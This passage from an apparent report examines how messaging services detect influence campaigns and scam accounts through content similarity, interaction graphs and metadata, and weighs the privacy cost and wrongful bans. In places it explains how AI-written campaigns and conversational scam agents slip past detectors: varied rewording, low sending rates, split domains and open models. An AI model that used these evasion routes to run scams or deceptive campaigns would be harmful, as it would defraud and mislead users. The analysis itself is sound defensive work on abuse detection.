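A detector based on similar content can't distinguish members of a campaign from channels that the campaign persuaded. When the researchers placed campaign posts in the feeds of some simulated channels, 10 to 15 channels in each run repeated the story in their own words within a day of seeing it. Most had received the campaign's posts directly. Some of these 10 to 15 channels then appeared among the false alarms.

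### What gave away real networks on Telegram

Kireev and colleagues studied the kind of network that similarity methods find easily. They linked two accounts if both had posted the same message of more than ten characters. The 6,250 propaganda accounts formed one large network, while most ordinary users had no links.

*Digital occupation* (2025), a report from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes 3,634 automated accounts that the lab and the company OpenMinds identified. The accounts posted pro-Russian comments in Telegram channels for occupied parts of Ukraine between January 2024 and April 2025. Odd phrasing and errors of meaning in grammatical sentences suggested that AI had written many of the comments.

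The investigators found the network by looking for accounts that posted unusually many comments and for identical comments, especially ones posted by several accounts. One account posted 1,391 comments in a single day. Timing didn't help, because the bots' comments followed the same daily pattern as real users'. The operators had a tool for rewording messages but still reused its output, and only about a third of the 316,790 comments were unique.

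This case shows that looking for repetition can catch a careless AI-assisted campaign, but it doesn't show that the method catches most AI-assisted campaigns. The search selected accounts for high volume and duplicate text, so it would have missed any that posted rarely and never repeated themselves. DFRLab notes that the bots that survived longest on Telegram tended to post less.

A network in Moldova came closer to the reworded campaigns in the TeleTwin experiment. According to an OpenMinds analysis that Kyiv Post republished before the country's parliamentary election in September 2025, 462 accounts left 62,229 comments on Moldovan Telegram channels in eleven weeks, and 95% of the comments were unique. An identical-text detector would have found little. OpenMinds combined an algorithm with human checks but did not publish the algorithm's details, so it isn't clear which signal came first.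 The analysis does describe several giveaways:

- **Theme.** All 13 comments under a post about rain came from bots, and they tried to turn the weather into an attack on President Maia Sandu.
- **Volume.** One account left 2,815 comments under a single post, of which 2,620 were unique.
- **Links.** 118 accounts promoted the same AI-generated video in 3,639 comments.
- **Places.** 347 of the 462 accounts were also active in Russian and Ukrainian channels, where they posted about subjects unrelated to Moldova.

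Where accounts comment may be the most durable of these signals. A similarity network can link accounts that comment in the same unusual combination of channels. Rewording the messages doesn't change that combination, and an operator who wants to reach particular audiences has to appear where they are. The shared channels resemble the overlap between scammers' victims. Nobody appears to have tested this method on a campaign whose members were known in advance, and an operator could evade it by keeping each account to one channel, though that would require more accounts.

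Kireev and colleagues proposed a different signal, the mismatch between a comment and the message it answers. The propaganda accounts pasted prepared texts under messages that contained certain keywords, so their replies rarely contained words like "you" or "yes". A classifier that compared the two messages was 97.4% accurate on equal numbers of propaganda and ordinary messages. But propaganda made up only 1.8% of all messages, so if the classifier made errors at the same rate on both kinds, only about 41% of its flags would be correct. Language models make the mismatch easier to avoid. The Moldovan bots already adapted their comments to each post, though sometimes absurdly.

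Investigators find some operations without network analysis. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used the company's models, the Iranian one partly for mass commenting. A company that supplies the model can examine the operator's requests no matter how much the resulting comments vary, but an operator can avoid this by running an open model.

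### Coordination that isn't deceptive

A trade union might ask 200 members to post about a strike at noon, with the same three hashtags and a link to its website. Every account would resemble every other, so the group would have a density of 1, higher than the 0.98 of the September group on TikTok. The similarity network would correctly show that these accounts coordinated, but not whether they deceived anyone.

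*Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) treats as separate questions whether the content is careless with evidence, whether the actors are authentic, whether they coordinate, and whether they hide what they are doing. The union members are real people who coordinate openly, while the operator of 200 invented strikers uses fake identities and hides the operation. Anonymity alone doesn't show deception, since people under authoritarian governments may need it, but pretending to be someone else does.

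Coordination can also appear without anyone organising it, such as when thousands of people react to the same event. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. So a similarity network could correctly find a group of automated accounts that behave alike even though no operator planned a campaign.

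One of the TikTok groups was hard to judge. Its accounts asked for donations to families in Gaza. Their videos had identical hashtags and descriptions, and opened with unrelated clips to hold viewers' attention. Families could honestly produce such videos by copying a template from a volunteer. Luceri and colleagues suspected deception mainly because some accounts also used the same PayPal links and profile pictures and swapped usernames. Those details are evidence of who controls the accounts, which similar posts can't establish.

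The objection therefore applies strongly to treating density or similarity as proof, but much less to using them to choose which accounts to investigate. The August group on TikTok was convincing because its usernames, watermarks and posting times supported the same conclusion as its hashtags. A quiet AI-written campaign with varied posts and plausible profiles would offer few such confirmations, and similarity scores alone would group it with aggregators and like-minded news channels.

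## Which messaging services can see the graph?

Detectors that use an interaction graph need a record of who wrote to whom, and messaging services differ widely in how much of that record they have. E-mail providers, mobile carriers and Telegram know the sender and recipient of the messages they carry. WhatsApp can observe who messages whom but says it keeps no general log. Signal designed its service so that it usually can't tell who sent a message.

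A service that encrypts messages can still have a graph, depending on what the company chooses to record. Messenger, Meta's other large messaging app, also offers end-to-end encryption, so Meta can't give the police the text of encrypted chats. But according to Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities*, it still provides message and call logs.

### E-mail and text messages

A mail server needs the recipient's address to deliver a message, and it normally logs the sender, recipients and time. The Brazilian department and Cohen and Hendler's provider both kept such logs. Most providers can also read the text, so they can combine a content filter with contact history, as Cisco does.

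Mobile carriers are in much the same position with SMS. While defending its own practice in January 2021, WhatsApp said that carriers have traditionally stored who messages and calls whom, NDTV reported. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs*, for example, list telephone connection records and stored text messages among the data that Google can hand over from Google Voice, its internet telephone service. A carrier can't follow a conversation on WhatsApp or Signal because it crosses the carrier's network as encrypted internet traffic.

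Text messages have carried much less spam than e-mail. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) cites an analysis, publicised by the US wireless industry's trade association, that put spam at 2.8% of SMS messages and 50% of e-mail. The association benefits from a low SMS figure, and the analysis is now old. If the figures were right, a detector that caught 90% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate messages would have a precision of 99% on e-mail and 72% on SMS.

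### What WhatsApp records

WhatsApp says that keeping individual records of whom its roughly three billion users message would be bad for privacy. Its *Guide for Law Enforcement* says that the company stores no transaction logs of delivered messages in the ordinary course of its service. But WhatsApp also says that it can see who is messaging whom "once a problem is identified", for instance when an account sends 1,000 messages a minute.

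Under its privacy policy, WhatsApp collects the time, frequency and duration of a user's activities and interactions, as well as the IP address, the device model and when the user was last online. Users who turn on contact upload regularly send it the phone numbers in their address books. WhatsApp also has a list of the numbers in each group, because it needs one to deliver the group's messages. So it holds two other networks, one of who has whose number and one of who shares a group.

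The address-book network can partly replace the missing one. In the worked example, account X writes to six strangers and account Y writes to six colleagues. None of the strangers has X's number, while the colleagues probably all have Y's, so the two accounts look different before anyone replies. A real person with a new phone number is harder to classify because they aren't in anyone's address book yet. WhatsApp said in 2019 that in this case it considers other evidence, such as how suspicious the account's registration was.

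WhatsApp can also start a log for one person. In *Lawful Interception of Communication by Security and Intelligence Organizations*, Geist (2024), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reviews the services' published policies and describes how WhatsApp, once it approves a legal request, records whom the user communicates with, when, from which IP address and by what means. An FBI guide covered in Rolling Stone's *FBI Document Says the Feds Can Get Your WhatsApp Data* said that WhatsApp could supply the source and destination of a target's messages every 15 minutes.

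If WhatsApp starts logging an account's messages only after suspecting it, the log may miss the opening messages that nobody answered, which would make a scam account's reciprocity look high. WhatsApp also couldn't measure the account's clustering unless it logged the messages of the account's contacts, who are more likely to be victims than suspects.

Businesses are an exception because many let Meta store their WhatsApp messages, and WhatsApp doesn't count those chats as end-to-end encrypted. According to Meta's *Data Privacy & Security*, Meta deletes the identifiers of senders and recipients within 30 days of a message's last status update. Legitimate shops and support desks have the same star-shaped pattern of contacts as scammers, so it helps that some of them are identified as businesses and leave a fuller record.

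### How WhatsApp finds abusive accounts

The 2019 paper describes checks on accounts at three stages, including registration and messaging. At registration, WhatsApp looked at the IP address, the carrier, and whether someone had recently abused a similar phone number or the same computer network. Once an account began sending messages, WhatsApp checked how fast it sent them. An account that tried to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering, was almost certainly abusive, and WhatsApp banned such accounts automatically.

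After a report or a block, WhatsApp considered the relationship between the two people. A report about the first message from an unknown number counted for more than a report from someone who had started the conversation. In the second case, WhatsApp checked whether a group of people was filing false reports to silence somebody. So WhatsApp already used who wrote first, one of the more useful facts in an interaction graph, to weigh reports.

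In the slides *How WhatsApp fights Spam & Abuse*, Bajaj, an engineer at WhatsApp from 2019 to 2021, argues that spam detection doesn't need message content. It relies mainly on behaviour and reputation. Behaviour includes the account's age and how many messages it sent in the past 30 seconds. Reputation is the share of earlier accounts from the same place that WhatsApp had banned. In the slides' example, WhatsApp had banned 12 of the 20 accounts on a network, 5 of the 8 in one block of its addresses and 23 of the 30 with the same phone prefix. Checking reputation forces spammers to keep buying new numbers and connections.

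Bajaj also describes two faster alternatives to checking whether a message is spam. WhatsApp could check whether the account is automated or, faster still, only whether the software is a known spamming program, but each faster check catches less. Speed matters because, according to the slides, a delay of a few hundred milliseconds can increase spam by 20–30%.

A conversational scam evades several of these checks. An account that opens five conversations a day isn't sending fast enough to stand out. WhatsApp's 2019 paper treated sending without ever triggering the "typing" indicator as a sign of automation, but the agent in Gressel and colleagues' experiment already waited and made typos, and the indicator is no harder to fake. Reputation checks should work better, since a language model doesn't supply phone numbers. One of WhatsApp's main sources of labels was "people we eventually caught",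 which leaves out the spammers it never caught.

#### The ban totals

| Period | Accounts banned | What WhatsApp or Meta says about them |
|---|---|---|
| Three months to February 2019 | Over 2 million a month | Over 75% had no recent user report; roughly 20% banned at registration |
| First half of 2025 | 6.8 million in six months | Linked to scam centres |
| 2026 | Tens of millions a month | Often without a recent user report |

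The 2026 figure comes from Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud*. WhatsApp's users have doubled since 2019, from 1.5 billion to 3 billion, while its bans have risen about tenfold or more. The faster growth in bans could come from more abuse, better detection or more scammers registering again after a ban, and we can't tell these apart from the totals alone.

The scam-centre bans reported in the BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says* average 1.1 million a month, a small part of the tens of millions of accounts banned each month.

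A ban without a user report shows that an automatic system acted first, but not that the system used the graph. In 2019, bans at registration made up about 20 of the 75 percentage points, if nobody had reported those accounts. WhatsApp caught the remaining 55 or so while the accounts were active, and sending speed alone could explain many of those bans. The totals also leave out the accounts that WhatsApp missed and the people it banned by mistake. In 2021 ProPublica pointed out that Meta, then called Facebook, published quarterly enforcement figures for Facebook and Instagram but none for WhatsApp.

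### Signal and sealed sender

Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a non-profit foundation, had an estimated 40 million users in 2022. In March 2026 Signal (2026) published its response to a US grand jury that had asked about 37 phone numbers. Seven had no account, and Signal had nothing from the period in question for another 24. For the other six, it supplied when each account was created and when it last connected, which was all the grand jury had asked for. In November 2026 Signal disclosed on its *Government Requests* page that it had received a second subpoena from the same court.

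Even a service that stores no contacts handles them for a moment. Until 2018, a phone sending a Signal message first logged in to the server, which therefore knew the sender as well as the recipient. The login prevented people from impersonating others, and it let the server limit how fast an account could send. Sealed sender, which jlund (2018), in *Technology preview*, introduced on Signal's blog, does both jobs without the login:

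1. The sender's phone periodically fetches a short-lived certificate from the server, containing the sender's phone number, public key and an expiry time.
2. The phone encrypts the message as usual. It then encrypts the result again together with the certificate, in an outer layer that only the recipient's phone can open.
3. The phone hands this package to the server without logging in. It attaches the recipient's delivery token, a 96-bit code derived from a key that the recipient shares only with certain people.
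4. The server checks the token against the one that the recipient registered, and delivers the package.
5. The recipient's phone opens the outer layer and checks that the certificate is valid and matches the key that sealed it.

The token defends against spam. Users share the key behind it with their contacts, with people they approve and in conversations they start. Blocking someone who has the key makes the phone generate a new one. A stranger has no token and must send the message the old way, with a login, so the server can identify the sender. It could also count how many strangers an account is writing to, though Signal keeps no record of contacts.

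Signal would see almost nothing of a scam after the opening message. Starting a conversation shares the scammer's key with the victim, so the victim's first reply can be sealed, and the scammer's later messages can be sealed once the victim accepts the conversation. Signal could therefore measure roughly how many strangers an account messages, but not reciprocity, clustering or the length of conversations. Some users also choose to accept sealed messages from anyone, which hides the sender of the opening message too.

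Even with sealed sender, anyone who can watch the server's traffic can still work out who is talking to whom by matching IP addresses and timing. For example, a package for Ben might arrive from Ana's IP address, followed seconds later by one for Ana from Ben's. According to the 2018 post, protection against such matching was still in development.

Signal fights spam with very little data. *Improving first impressions on Signal* (jimio, 2021) explains that when a user reports a message request as spam, the phone sends the server only the number that started the conversation and a one-time message ID. After repeated reports, or if traffic appears automated, Signal may require the sender to pass a test before sending more messages. Signal publishes the code of its apps and nearly all of its server, but it keeps its anti-spam code secret because spammers would read it. Outsiders therefore can't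 check how well it works.

### Telegram

Telegram stores ordinary chats on its own servers so that users can open them on any device. According to its policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, these chats are heavily encrypted and the keys are kept in data centres in other jurisdictions. This protects the chats from thieves and rogue local engineers, but Telegram holds the keys, so it has access to each message's content, sender, recipient and time. It could therefore calculate every measure in this field for its own users. Only the optional "secret chats" are end-to-end encrypted.

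Telegram's use of this data is less clear. To prevent spam and abuse, it may collect IP addresses, devices and past usernames, which it keeps for at most 12 months. According to Common Sense's *Telegram Messenger*, Telegram's moderators may also check messages that recipients have reported. Telegram's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says the company stores only what it needs to run "a secure and feature-rich messaging service", which could cover a lot of data.

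Telegram was long known for ignoring governments' requests for information. In September 2024, less than a month after French authorities arrested its chief executive, Pavel Durov, Telegram changed its terms and said it would give IP addresses and phone numbers in response to valid legal requests (Fortune, 2024).

Much of the research on influence campaigns uses Telegram because its public channels and groups are open to outsiders. Only the company can see the private chats, where the scams take place.

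### How many providers use the graph?

*Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) provides the best evidence on actual practice, from a survey run between April and June 2021. Pfefferkorn approached 58 people at more than 50 organisations and analysed 13 responses, including ones about WhatsApp, Messenger and an unnamed encrypted messaging service. Nine respondents used metadata to detect abuse, and all nine used it against spam and bots. They all used IP addresses, account names and the frequency of actions, but only five used the social graph.

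The respondents also chose the most useful of three methods for each kind of abuse: automated content scanning, metadata or user reports. For spam, the three tied. For bots, user reports came first overall, but metadata came first among the nine providers that scanned content. So even companies that can read messages don't clearly prefer doing so to find spam.

Thirteen answers are weak evidence, and most came from companies where Pfefferkorn or a supervisor had contacts. The survey didn't define "most useful" or "social graph". "Social graph" could mean message logs, friend lists or address books, so it isn't clear that any of the five used an interaction graph in the strict sense.

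Academic research has neglected the subject too. *SoK* (2023), a survey of work on moderating encrypted services, found that only 14% of the proposals it covered used metadata, not counting those that inspect network traffic. It calls for more research comparing the accuracy of metadata and user reports with that of scanning.

### Partial views

No service has the whole graph. Suppose a mail provider serves a share $s$ of all addresses, spread at random. It sees an edge if at least one end belongs to a customer, so the share of edges it sees is

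$$v = 1 - (1-s)^2$$

A provider with 30% of all addresses sees every contact of its own customers, but only about 51% of the links among those contacts. An account like Y, with a true clustering of 0.6, would score about 0.31.

For an outside sender, by contrast, the provider sees only the 30% of recipients who are its customers, so a sender with 50 recipients appears to have 15. But it sees all the mail among those 15, so the clustering it measures is about right. Customers aren't spread at random. Colleagues usually share a provider, so the provider misses less mail within a company than the formula suggests. Applying one threshold to both insiders and outsiders would still be a mistake.

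Scams that move between apps split the evidence further. In one Cambodian operation, a text message led to WhatsApp and then to Telegram. Suppose 1,000 people get such a text, 30 tap the link and open a WhatsApp chat, and 15 continue on Telegram. The carrier's records would show a sender whom nobody answers, which looks like spam. WhatsApp's would show an account that 30 people messaged first, as customers might message a shop, and Telegram's would show 15 long, two-way conversations. *WhatsApp cracks down on 6.8M scam accounts in global takedown* (Paganini, 2025) describes moving between platforms as a way to avoid detection. Only the carrier would see the low reciprocity typical of older spam, and it can't block the conversations that continue on other apps.

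The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to let their users exchange messages with people on other services, but this may not combine the parts of the graph that each service sees. *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023) gives the example of a Signal user who adds people on WhatsApp to a group, one of whom adds people on Telegram. It isn't clear which company would enforce limits on forwarding in that group. The Act lets companies share only the personal data that is "strictly necessary", but the paper warns that this could be a lot, since providers rely so heavily on metadata to stop abuse.

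### The privacy cost

Metadata gives defenders of encryption an answer to governments, which often argue that a company that can't scan messages can't stop abuse. *Outside Looking In* argues that user reports and metadata analysis are effective against spam, harassment and other abuse without weakening encryption, and the 2022 report is sceptical of most proposals for detecting content. Pfefferkorn draws a similar conclusion from the survey.

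A record of who messages whom is sensitive even without the messages' content, because it can show that someone contacted an oncology clinic, a divorce lawyer or a journalist. Geist cites a ruling in which the Supreme Court of Canada found that metadata can expose "intimate details about a user's interests, habits, and identity". Authorities also request the data that services hold. In the first half of 2022, Canadian authorities alone sent WhatsApp 1,149 legal requests and 1,710 emergency ones, and WhatsApp produced some data for 83.7% of them. Canadian internet providers had given out customers' details without a warrant hundreds of thousands of times before a separate ruling required one in 2014.

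Keeping less data weakens detection, but how much depends on the method. Cohen and Hendler's detector built communities from one day of logs at a time, so a provider could delete each day's log soon afterwards. SybilEdge learned from three months of friend requests. It relies on data about which people fake accounts tend to approach, and a service finds out only later that an account was fake. The service would have to keep each new account's list of contacts until it had judged whether the account was fake. It could then store a few averages for each recipient and delete the list.

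A service could reduce the trade-off between privacy and detection by logging only first messages to strangers, which are the most useful for detection. That log would leave out nearly all messages between friends, relatives and colleagues. It would still include a first message to a clinic or a journalist, so the service would need to delete it quickly. Signal's delivery tokens already distinguish strangers from people the recipient has accepted.

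#### Counting without a list

A service can also estimate how many people an account has written to without storing who they are. In a standard method called linear counting, each account gets a row of, say, 256 zeros. A scrambling function assigns every phone number a position in the row, and writing to that number changes the position to 1. Writing to the same person again changes nothing. If the row has $m$ positions and $z$ of them are still 0, the estimated number of recipients is

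$$\hat{n} = m \ln\frac{m}{z}$$

After the account messages 100 people, about 173 positions are still 0, and the formula gives 100. A second row, for the people who have written to the account, would allow a rough estimate of reciprocity. Clustering can't be measured, because it depends on pairs of contacts, which the row doesn't record.

The row still leaks a little information about whom a user has messaged. After 100 recipients, about a third of the positions are 1, so a 1 at a particular person's position is very weak evidence of contact. After six recipients, a stranger's position would be 1 only about 2% of the time, so a 1 is good evidence. Ordinary users, who write to few people, would therefore have the least protection. The service could fix this by changing the scrambling function every day and deleting the old one, but it would then miss replies that arrive later.

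Other compromises move the check to the phone, as WhatsApp's Scam Alert does. When a scam moves between apps, two companies could compare their lists of suspected victims by phone number, which is often the only information about the victim that both companies have. Cryptographic methods let them find the numbers on both lists without revealing the rest. Each company would still learn that the people on both lists use the other service and may have been defrauded there.

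## What should a service do when the graph flags a sender?

When the graph flags a sender, a service should usually warn recipients or limit the sender's new contacts, and should ban the account only if other evidence supports the flag. In the earlier comparison of scammers with salespeople, 2,000 of the 3,600 flagged accounts were honest, even after the service checked for overlap with known scammers' targets. Banning all 3,600 would cut off those 2,000 people, but if the service only warned recipients, those senders might lose just a few replies.

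### What each mistake costs

| Response | Cost to an honest sender | Effect on a scammer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to recipients | Some people don't answer | Loses the recipients who heed it |
| Cap on new contacts | Can't reach new people for a while | Needs more accounts |
| Delay | Messages arrive late | Loses time, during which reports may arrive |
| Human review | Little, unless the reviewer is wrong | Keeps working until the reviewer decides |
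| Ban | Loses the account, its contacts and its history | Loses the account and every conversation on it |

Suppose that acting against a scam account prevents harm $B$, that acting against an honest account does harm $H$, and that a share $\pi$ of the flagged accounts are abusive. Acting does more good than harm if $\pi B > (1-\pi)H$, or

$$\pi > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

With invented values, a warning might prevent 5 units of harm if the sender is a scammer and cause 1 unit if the sender is honest, so warnings are worthwhile once about 17% of flags are correct. A ban might prevent 20 units and cause 60, so bans are worthwhile only once 75% of flags are correct. In the example, 44% of flags are correct, which is enough to justify a warning but not a ban.

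Human review can reduce wrongful bans. If reviewers judged nine out of ten scammers and nine out of ten honest accounts correctly, they would ban 1,440 scammers and 200 honest accounts, so 88% of the bans would be right. At ten minutes per account, the work would take 600 hours. Reviewers on an encrypted service can't read the chats, though, so they may do much worse.

People can reasonably disagree about $B$. A romance-baiting account can take someone's life savings, and if the harm it does equals the harm of a wrong ban, the threshold falls to 50%. $H$ depends partly on the service, because a wrong ban that a person reverses within an hour does far less harm than a permanent one.

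### Warnings about strangers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was testing Facebook warnings that use the graph directly. A user who sends or receives a friend request sees an alert if the other account shows signs of suspicious activity, such as having few mutual friends with the user or listing a different country in its profile. The user can then reject the request or block the account. Meta did not say how many mutual friends count as few, or whether the alerts had reduced fraud.

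Checking for mutual friends is more specific than clustering because it compares two accounts. In the first worked example, most of account Y's colleagues would share friends with Y, while the strangers account X contacts would share none with X. But somebody who has just moved abroad and wants to add a neighbour may match both of Meta's published signs. A mistaken alert is a minor problem for that person, who can explain themselves to the neighbour. The larger risk is that people who see many mistaken alerts will ignore the correct ones.

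If a Messenger chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, such as a dubious job offer, the app warns the user and offers to send recent messages to an AI system for review. This order makes sense for an encrypted service because contact history helps select the chats to check, and the user decides whether to share any text.

### Caps on new contacts

In October 2025 WhatsApp said it would test a monthly cap on messages to people who don't reply. 9to5Mac reported that three messages to someone the user met at a conference would count towards the cap unless that person answered. MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025) reports that WhatsApp was trying different limits in several countries, and that a pop-up would tell users how many messages they had left. Users who reached the cap could still reply in existing chats and answer calls, according to WABetaInfo's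 *WhatsApp beta for Android 2.25.31.5*. WhatsApp was also developing a form where users could request an exception for reasons such as contacting customers, inviting people to an event or reconnecting after changing phones.

A year later, Colombian media reported that WhatsApp was limiting users to 150 new chats a month. According to El Pilón's *¿Podría usted quedarse sin enviar mensajes en WhatsApp?*, the limit applied to some users, and WhatsApp had been introducing it gradually since September 2026. Pulzo's *WhatsApp limita a 150 el número de chats nuevos* (2026) reports the limit for personal accounts but dates it to 2024. A limit on new chats is simpler than the 2025 plan, which counted unanswered messages.

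Whether a cap counts every new chat or only unanswered messages matters for scams that get replies. Suppose the cap is 150 a month, each stranger gets one opening message, and an operation wants to reach 100,000 strangers in a month. If only unanswered messages count, an account with a 5% reply rate can reach about 158 people, and one with a 40% reply rate can reach 250. The operation needs 634 accounts at the lower rate and 400 at the higher one, so better conversation makes the cap easier to evade. If every new chat counts, it needs 667 accounts either way. But the stricter rule is harder on honest people, such as a wedding organiser who messages 200 guests and would hit the cap even if they all answered.

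Neither version would stop the 2,000 accounts in the earlier example, which each write to 50 strangers over ten days. The operation could repeat the campaign three times a month, and each account would start exactly 150 chats. It could also use the exception form, since a scammer can claim to be organising an event.

WhatsApp limits other kinds of outreach too. *WhatsApp Business gets hit with new messaging limits* (Gülen, March 2025) describes a test that limited individuals' broadcast messages but allowed at least 30 a month. By May 2026, WABetaInfo found that the limit was reaching more users and regions. WhatsApp is also introducing usernames, with an optional key that a stranger must know before sending a first message. *WhatsApp посилить захист від спаму* (InternetUA, 2026) describes a test of six-character keys, which raise the possible combinations from 10,000 to about 1.3 billion.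 People who already have the user's phone number don't need the key, so it doesn't stop scammers who buy lists of numbers.

#### Delays

A service could also hold back some of a flagged sender's messages. For example, it could deliver the first ten, wait a day, and deliver the rest only if somebody has replied. With a 5% reply rate, 60% of senders would get no replies, so the rest of their messages would not be delivered. With a 40% reply rate, only 0.6% of senders would be blocked this way. The test would therefore catch much old-style spam but would rarely catch a persuasive model.

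Delay is still useful because it gives the service time to collect reports and a slower content filter time to confirm the flag. Confirmation took ten days on average in Cohen and Hendler's logs.

### Gmail's rules for bulk senders

Gmail judges bulk senders by recipients' complaints instead of their pattern of contacts, which avoids confusing newsletters with spam. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a bulk sender sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts all mail from the same primary domain together, and a sender that meets the threshold once is permanently classified as a bulk sender.

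Bulk senders must authenticate their mail and include a one-click unsubscribe option in promotional messages. They should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. A newsletter with 5,000 Gmail readers should therefore get fewer than 5 reports a day and never as many as 15.

The penalties are graduated. A spam-report rate above 0.1% makes messages less likely to reach the inbox, and a sender above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. Gmail may send unauthenticated mail to the spam folder, or reject it temporarily or permanently with an error code that identifies the problem. Google tightened enforcement in November 2025. The FAQ gives no figures on how much unwanted mail the rules have stopped.

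An AI-driven scam could avoid much of this. An operator sending 10,000 messages a day could split them across three unrelated domains and stay well below 5,000 on each, and convincing messages might also keep its complaint rate low. The rules are therefore better at keeping honest bulk senders considerate than at finding dishonest ones.

### Honest senders with a spammer's graph

Different honest senders resemble spammers for different reasons, so the same response affects them differently:

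- **Newsletters** write to many people who never answer. A cap on unanswered messages would stop them, but a record of sign-ups can show that their readers asked for the mail.
- **Charities** may write once a year to thousands of past donors. The history of contact is thin, and a service that keeps only a month of logs has no record of it.
- **Recruiters** write first to people who have never heard of them. One who approaches ten candidates every working day would start about 200 chats a month, well over WhatsApp's reported limit.
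- **Organisers** contact many people in a few days, often at a time when a delay or ban does the most damage.
- **Newcomers** have few ties of any kind. A warning or a cap hurts them most, since making new contacts is exactly what they need to do.

Businesses whose AI agents lawfully contact customers are even harder to distinguish from scammers, because they have similar workloads as well as similar patterns of contacts. A clinic's agent that confirms appointments has long conversations with hundreds of people who don't know each other, and may answer within seconds all day. A rule against automated accounts would ban the clinic along with the scammer. The useful differences are that the clinic's patients gave it their numbers and that the clinic can prove who it is.

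WhatsApp has separate rules for businesses, which start with a low limit on how many people they can message in a day. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Changes to WhatsApp messaging limits* (2025), from October 2025 a new business starts at 250 and can rise to 2,000, 10,000, 100,000 and then no limit. To move up, it must send what Meta considers high-quality messages and have used at least half of its current limit in the past seven days. In *Messaging Limits*, Meta promises the increase within six hours.

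Penalties rise in steps too. iFynx's *Why Do WhatsApp Business Numbers Get Banned?* (2026), a software company's summary of Meta's rules, lists a warning, a 1-to-3-day block on templates (the pre-approved messages that open conversations), a 5-to-30-day block on all messages, and finally an account lock. These steps suit a graph flag well because the business has time to correct a mistake before it loses its number. But a fraudulent business that few people complain about might move up through the messaging limits as easily as an honest one.

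### Wrongful bans and failed appeals

The bans that users contested in 2026 show what happens when a service automatically uses its harshest response. None of the cases below is known to have involved an interaction graph, but they are evidence about appeals.

Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, on 17 October 2026, during a national day of action. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers couldn't post until after 5 p.m., about three and a half hours after the suspension (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). Meta first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it blamed a tool built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that was reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more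 anyway*). The tool read at about four times the speed of ordinary browsing (The News International, 2026, *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account*). Meta's system may have correctly detected software at work, but that was a poor reason to silence the account.

Ordinary users had more trouble getting a correction. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes Camille Hanson, who taught English to nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. In Toronto, Jasmine Ault lost a 20-year-old Facebook account. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and that she could then reach only chatbots. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts after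 hackers seized them. A graph detector could lead to the same mistake if it correctly flagged a hijacked account's behaviour and the service then banned the owner.

Constantin reports that more than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, received over 750 public comments for its decision *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*. Many came from people who said they had received no explanation or couldn't appeal. Neither number measures how often Meta's bans are wrong, because people with grievances are the most likely to sign or comment.

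Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. It also told the New York Times that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. We can't tell the error rate from a 13% reduction, and even a low rate can mean many wrongful bans. If a service bans 20 million accounts a month, in line with WhatsApp's totals, and 99% of those bans are right, 200,000 are wrong. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees quoted by the Guardian complained that mistakes had become harder to correct as Meta cut its human staff.

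Meta can provide fast human review when the stakes are high enough. Wallace reports that after Brazil's electoral court threatened Meta with daily fines, the company promised that a person would check any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

#### What an appeal against a graph flag needs

The Oversight Board upheld the ban in a case about threats against a journalist, but criticised the process. It wants platforms to give detailed reasons, disclose any automation, accept written explanations from users and prioritise human review of borderline cases. It also found no penalty for severe violations between ordinary strikes and a permanent ban, and suggested long but temporary suspensions where there are mitigating factors.

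Those principles are harder to apply to a graph flag. A user who appeals over a post can defend the post, but a flag for low clustering is based on a pattern across dozens of conversations, none of which breaks a rule. The service would have to tell a salesperson something like "you wrote to 50 people who don't know each other" and ask why. A good answer would cite a customer list, a business registration or an event. A language model can invent all of these, so a reviewer should check them against facts the service already has, such as whether the recipients had the sender's number.

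A service should also publish its error rates for different groups of users. In the Telegram experiment, false alarms were much more common for some political perspectives than for others, and an overall error rate would not show that.

### Does a higher cost still deter?

Boykin and Roychowdhury argued that an anti-spam measure works by making spam unprofitable. If a filter stops a share $p$ of spam and a share $q$ of users have it, a spammer who sends $N$ messages at a cost of $c$ each gets $N(1-pq)$ of them delivered. The cost per delivered message is therefore

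$$\frac{cN}{N(1-pq)} = \frac{c}{1-pq}$$

If 90% of users have a filter that stops 90% of spam, the spammer's cost is multiplied by 1/0.19, or about 5.3. If only 1% of users have a filter that stops 99.9% of spam, the cost rises by just 1%. Boykin and Roychowdhury add that each legitimate message lost to a filter makes people less willing to use it. If false alarms reduced the share of users with the first filter from 90% to 50%, the multiplier would fall from 5.3 to 1.8.

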